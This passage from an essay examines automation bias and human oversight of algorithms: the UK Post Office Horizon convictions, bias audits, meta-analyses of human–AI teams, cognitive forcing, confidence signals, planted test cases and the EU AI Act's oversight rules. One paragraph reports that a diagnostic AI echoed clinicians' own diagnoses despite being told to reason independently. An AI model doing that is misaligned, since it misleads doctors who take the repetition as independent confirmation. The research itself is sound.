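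The number of convictions the presumption caused is less certain. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) notes that prosecutors apparently didn't invoke it in the Horizon cases, though it may have influenced them anyway, since a prosecutor need not mention what everyone in court assumes. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the Ministry also cautioned that new rules of evidence would not address deliberate failures to disclose. A prosecutor willing to hide known bugs might have assured the court under section 69 that the computer was working.

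An older case suggests that section 69 might not have been enough. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, and forensic investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls. In *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, Flinders describes the case of Patricia Owen, who was convicted in 1998 of stealing £6,000, when section 69 was still in force. In March 2026, the House of Lords heard that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

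Each Horizon prosecution looked like the case of one dishonest person. Suppose a bug creates a false shortfall in 1 of every 200 branches each year. A court that sees one of those subpostmasters has no reason to suspect a pattern, and the thousands of branches whose accounts balance count as evidence against her. Across 10,000 branches, though, the bug would produce 50 suspects a year, and someone who saw all 50 cases together might doubt the software. The Post Office could compare cases in this way, but the defendants couldn't, and many later said its helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems.

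Every conviction also seemed to confirm that Horizon worked. Hundreds of courts had accepted its figures, but their decisions weren't independent tests, because they all relied on the same software and lacked the same undisclosed information. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer told the Lords that a judge had dismissed out of hand a defendant's explanation of why she thought the computer was wrong.

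The pattern became public when people compared their cases. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, and subpostmasters had formed an action group by that September, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault, but they proved it in the High Court in 2019. After more than 100 successful appeals, Parliament passed a law to quash about 900 convictions, including some obtained by other prosecutors. The law took effect on 24 May 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

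### The presumption in 2026

The presumption that computers work correctly still stood after the convictions were quashed. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it. The Ministry wanted any reform to cover material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude material that a device records, such as text messages and photographs. The call closed in April 2025, and by September 2026 the Ministry's page still didn't link to a response.

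In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the Lords to abolish the presumption. Courts could still have admitted unchallenged computer evidence, but they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any challenged evidence was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that the government would act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, observed that this would leave the presumption in place. Parallel Parliament reports that he also said, citing a letter from the minister, that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements for computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

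The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, was more worried about the effects of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences". Computer evidence is routine in high-volume cases such as driving offences, so the concern is reasonable. But Chakrabarti's amendment would not have required such proof when nobody challenged the evidence. The committee approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), took effect on 5 October without changing the rules on hearsay, which the draft concerned.

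### Finding a fault in the rule itself

A program that applies one rule to every case can repeat a mistake thousands of times, but the same consistency makes the mistake easier to find. An auditor can rerun the program on old cases, change one fact about a person and see whether the score changes, or compare what later happened to people with the same score. A judge can't decide last year's cases again as though he had never seen them.

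In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Patients with the highest scores got help such as additional nursing and appointments. The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

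The program didn't use patients' race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program learned this difference, so its scores underestimated how sick Black patients were.

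Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients the program automatically selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When the researchers and the program's maker changed it to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 percent.

If thousands of doctors had chosen the patients one by one, the same bias could have been much harder to find. Each doctor might have passed over only a few Black patients, with a plausible reason each time, and there would have been no single formula to correct. Researchers can find biases in human decisions too, but they need records of many decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, cite a study that found Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team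 unexpectedly lost. Publishing that result doesn't remove the influence on the judges.

Auditors can still miss a program's bias if they test the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, so an audit that checked only whether the program predicted costs correctly would have found no bias. The researchers discovered the bias because they also had the patients' medical records and could measure how ill the patients were.

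Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that a faulty algorithm is easier to improve than a faulty human decision-maker if regulation is good. They also argue that existing rules give those who build and buy algorithms little incentive to get them right. Horizon's bugs could be corrected, like the health program's formula, but the subpostmasters couldn't examine the system, and the Post Office, which could, was using Horizon's output to prosecute them.

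## Which ways of dividing the work reduce errors?

Correcting a formula, as researchers did with the health program, prevents the same mistake in every later case. But day to day, most institutions rely on a person and a machine to catch each other's errors one case at a time. To learn whether the two make fewer errors together, researchers have to measure how well people do alone, how well the machine does alone and how well they do together.

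### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It distinguishes *augmentation*, in which people with AI do better than people alone, from *synergy*, in which they also do better than the AI alone. If a doctor is right in 70 percent of cases, an AI in 85 percent and the doctor with the AI in 80 percent, there is augmentation but no synergy, and the AI would make fewer errors by itself.

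Because the experiments measured different things, Vaccaro and colleagues put every result on a common scale:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

After a slight correction for small samples, combinations of people and automated systems scored on average 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below either the people or the systems alone, whichever did better.

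| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |
| People chose from fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

In one experiment, people did several tasks with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. They recognised fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. They classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. To get from 73 to 90 percent, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 birds.

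Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Part of the pattern may arise simply because the same gain from advice can be enough to outperform a weak AI but not a strong one. Suppose people make the final decision, as they did in over 95 percent of these systems, and advice raises their accuracy from 75 to 83 percent. The combination is then more accurate than an AI that scores 70 percent but less accurate than one that scores 95 percent.

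Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This doesn't support the idea that the problem was fading as AI improved, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

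The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage and warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread them.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if she prevents rare errors that do great harm, even if she adds a larger number of minor ones. In nearly all of the 106 experiments they reviewed, the person and the AI judged the same whole case. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

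### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who sees the machine's answer first may start from it and never form her own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think first, which they call *cognitive forcing*. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some had to choose before they saw a simulated AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation.

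Cognitive forcing made people follow wrong suggestions less often, but they still followed some. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most. Cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, though the second group may need more help.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings with the X-ray, and others saw them only after recording their own. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. They took no longer overall, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

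Deciding first therefore seems to make people stricter about accepting advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Whether that reduces errors depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. Suppose an AI and a doctor agree in 70 of 100 cases, and that in the other 30 the AI is right 20 times and the doctor 10 times.

| | Doctor's errors corrected | Correct answers abandoned | Net gain |
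|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the advice at once (accepts 70% of the good advice and 50% of the bad) | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Decides first (accepts 50% of the good advice and 30% of the bad) | 10 | 3 | 7 |

In this invented example, having the doctor decide before seeing the AI's advice prevents two errors caused by bad advice but leaves four of the doctor's own errors uncorrected. Deciding first would still be better if abandoning a correct answer did more than twice as much harm as leaving an error uncorrected. In the real experiment, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its findings at once did slightly better than those who decided first.

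Whether the person or the AI goes first may matter less if the person has to examine their disagreements. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians and an AI each assessed written cases, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. According to a summary of the trial, the clinicians were 85 percent accurate when the AI went first, 82 percent when it went second and 75 percent when they used only ordinary resources. The three-point difference between the two orders is small for a trial of this size.

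When the clinician goes first, the AI's answer can also become less independent. In this trial, the AI often repeated what the clinician had written when it went second, although its instructions were to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it went second and 3 percent when it went first, according to *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News). A doctor could mistake this repetition for confirmation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns the same influence, which can improve the AI's advice or make it worse. A hospital can prevent this influence by keeping the doctor's answer from the AI until both have finished.

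Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of independence on real patients in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI separately read the screening mammograms of 55,581 women, and a panel then discussed any that one of them had flagged. One radiologist plus the AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. Patients may also like this arrangement. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a consultation trusted a doctor less if she used AI for diagnosis, unless she had made her own assessment first.

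### Explanations and feedback

Explanations are supposed to help people see when an AI has reasoned badly, but people have to make the effort to check each explanation against the case. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. If an explanation makes good and bad advice equally persuasive, it reduces errors only as much as agreeing with the AI more often would.

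The pooled evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 update, AI assistance improved people's performance over working alone by more when it included explanations, but the researchers call that result exploratory, and it doesn't show that people using AI outperformed the AI alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think that most experiments never gave people a chance to learn to recognize when the AI is wrong. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations without this feedback, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone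 (g = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than that benchmark (g = 0.30), although the interval around this estimate includes zero.

None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the experiments with feedback could explain the difference. Doctors may also find feedback hard to use. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from treatment results that contradicted an AI's suggestions. In practice, the correct answers may also come late or, as with detained defendants, not at all.

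### Signals of confidence

An AI can also report its confidence in each answer, so that people know which cases to check. This works only if its confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. People need this because their own confidence is a poor guide. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis in 62.5 percent of cases when an AI's suggestion was correct and 40 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't vary with the AI's accuracy.

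Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested giving physicians outside information about the reliability of an AI's advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in their earlier trial, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. The design was meant to protect against these errors in two ways. It told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and it showed a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of other families.

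Physicians who got these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This is among the best evidence for any remedy, because Qazi and colleagues assigned professionals at random and reviewers scored the answers without knowing who had received the cues. But the trial can't show which cue helped, or whether the physicians checked the doubtful recommendations more carefully or just followed the light.

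The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in a hospital. They were added to ChatGPT's recommendations, so other models were unlikely to share them. But models do share many of their natural errors. Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 10 cases and the three other models make the same mistake in 6 of those. The light would then warn the physician about at most 4 of the errors, and a green light on the other 6 could make her more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

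### Accountability for accuracy

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used another flight simulation to test whether people check a machine more carefully if they expect to answer for their work. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other things, such as how quickly they responded, didn't have the same effect. Holding people accountable is inexpensive, but a person who checks more has less time for other tasks.

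How well a division of work reduces errors may also depend on whether people accept the responsibility as their own. In Mosier and colleagues (1998), telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Earlier research explains why being watched so often fails to help. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their decision process to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. Voters are close to the opposite kind of audience for a bail decision, since the judge knows which mistake they will punish. A hospital applying Lerner and Tetlock's finding would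 ask doctors what evidence they checked before accepting or rejecting a warning, and would ask about cases that ended well as often as about those that ended badly.

### Planted test cases

At many airports, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. This is called *threat image projection*. Whether the screener reports the threat or misses it, she then sees a message saying it was a test. Real work almost never provides this feedback, because real bombs are rare.

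The test images also make screeners see threats more often. If 1 bag in 10,000 contains a real weapon and the software adds a fake one to 1 in 50, a screener sees something to report about 200 times as often. Laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 give some reason to expect this to help. Volunteers who did short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback later missed fewer rare targets, even without feedback. They missed fewer because their threshold for reporting a target was lower, so an airport would also have more false alarms, which mean longer queues and needless bag searches.

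Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, warned that managers need many test images before they can judge one screener. A screener who catches 16 of 20 has an estimated detection rate of 80 percent, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. At the same rate over 400 images, the standard error is 2 points. The images must also resemble the threats screeners are supposed to find, because a screener could score well on familiar pictures of handguns and still miss a home-made bomb.

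A hospital could test its doctors by planting wrong AI recommendations among real ones, provided that safeguards kept the wrong ones from affecting patients. Experiments suggest that this would make doctors check more but might not stop them from following wrong recommendations. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some engineering students experienced wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training. They later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could fail, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

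### Sending each case to one or the other

If people often make a good machine's decisions worse, an institution could let the machine decide some cases alone and give people the rest. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes critics who say that a human reviewer only adds noise where AI consistently does better than people. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their experiment with radiologists that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, unless radiologists learn to use the AI's predictions properly.

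Dividing the cases can beat both even when the machine is less accurate overall, as in this invented example.

| Who decides | Correct in 700 routine cases | Correct in 300 difficult cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 665 (95%) | 255 (85%) | 920 |
| Machine | 686 (98%) | 210 (70%) | 896 |
| Machine decides routine cases, person decides difficult ones | 686 | 255 | 941 |

*Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) used past German mammograms to simulate a division in which the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and radiologists decided the rest. The AI alone was less accurate than the radiologists, but when it decided 63 percent of the mammograms, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for a radiologist alone. The simulation used the radiologists' old readings,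 so it assumed that they would read difficult mammograms just as well if they no longer saw easy ones. They might do better because cancer would be less rare among the cases they read, or worse because the work would be more tiring.

People don't seem to be good at choosing which cases to hand over to an AI. Fügener and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, had people and an AI classify images. The combination did better than the AI alone when the AI passed its uncertain cases to people, but not when people chose which cases to pass to the AI, because they couldn't tell which images they were likely to get wrong.

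The drawback is that nobody checks the machine's share of the cases. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of them, but the sample would have to be large to catch most of the machine's misses. If the machine clears 63,000 mammograms and misses cancer in 1 of every 1,000, a 5 percent sample would include only about three of the 63 missed cancers. That might be enough to reveal a sudden failure, but the other 60 patients would still have a false all-clear. MASAI tested a more cautious division on real patients, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

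### Evidence from real work

Most of these remedies have support only from experiments in which no patient, defendant or passenger could come to harm.

| Remedy | Experiments and simulations | Real work, among the studies described here |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Online participants, veterinary radiologists and clinicians | Independent readings in Swedish breast screening |
| Explanations and feedback | Many experiments, but none in the pooled studies assigned feedback at random | None |
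| Signals of confidence | A randomised trial with 72 physicians and written cases | None |
| Accountability for accuracy | Students and pilots in flight simulators | None |
| Planted test cases | Volunteers searching for rare targets, and students diagnosing faults | Routine use in airports, without a trial that measured real threats caught |
| Dividing the cases | A simulation with past mammograms, and an image-sorting experiment | MASAI's partial version |

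Breast screening leads research on how to divide work between people and automation, partly because different arrangements are easier to test there. Screening programmes read thousands of similar images and eventually learn who had cancer, whereas an airport can't run a trial that counts missed bombs.

### When the law requires a person to oversee the machine

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act covers many systems used in medicine, courts and policing but excludes those used only for military purposes. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

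The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if EU or national lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they can exempt police and border authorities, who are the most likely to arrest someone because of a false match.

These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

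Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. The policies require people to notice a machine's errors and override them without adding too many of their own, which in his account they can't reliably do. Because everyone assumes that they can, the policies make it acceptable for governments to use flawed tools. The agency and the company that sold the software can both say that a person made the decision.

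In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. It did so partly because judges remained free to disagree with the score. The court also required a written warning about the score's limitations. That warning would protect defendants only if it helped judges recognise wrong scores, and the court had no evidence that it would.

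Awareness alone didn't stop Skitka's students or the AI-trained physicians from following wrong advice. If regulators read Article 14 narrowly, little more than awareness would satisfy it, because it doesn't specify what share of a system's errors overseers must catch.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review the agency's case. This puts the burden of proof on the institution instead of the official who uses the algorithm. The process would also take time, during which people would keep making the decisions with their existing errors. The delay does harm if the algorithm would have prevented more errors than it caused.

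Some replies accept Green's evidence but dispute how widely it applies. The example of the call screeners in Allegheny County who resisted wrong scores suggests that oversight can work where the overseer has independent evidence and time to use it, so a rule could require those conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions: overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough control over their own attention and conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. An analyst with 20 seconds per target would fail at least the second condition.

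Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. She may also be there to explain the decision, treat the people affected with respect, or take responsibility for it. A defendant could reasonably want a judge to hear him even if the judge is no more accurate than a program. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state what the person is there to do and give her what she needs to do it. But these other reasons don't justify a policy that was supposed to reduce errors and doesn't, and a person whose real function is to take responsibility may be in Elish's moral crumple zone.

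Another answer is to make the designer responsible for keeping the overseer attentive, as Article 14 partly does. This has proved hard with cars. As Kahn and colleagues describe, American regulators found that Tesla's Autopilot, which steers while the driver watches the road, did too little to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and a rule that suspends the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Four months later, the regulators began investigating whether the update had worked.
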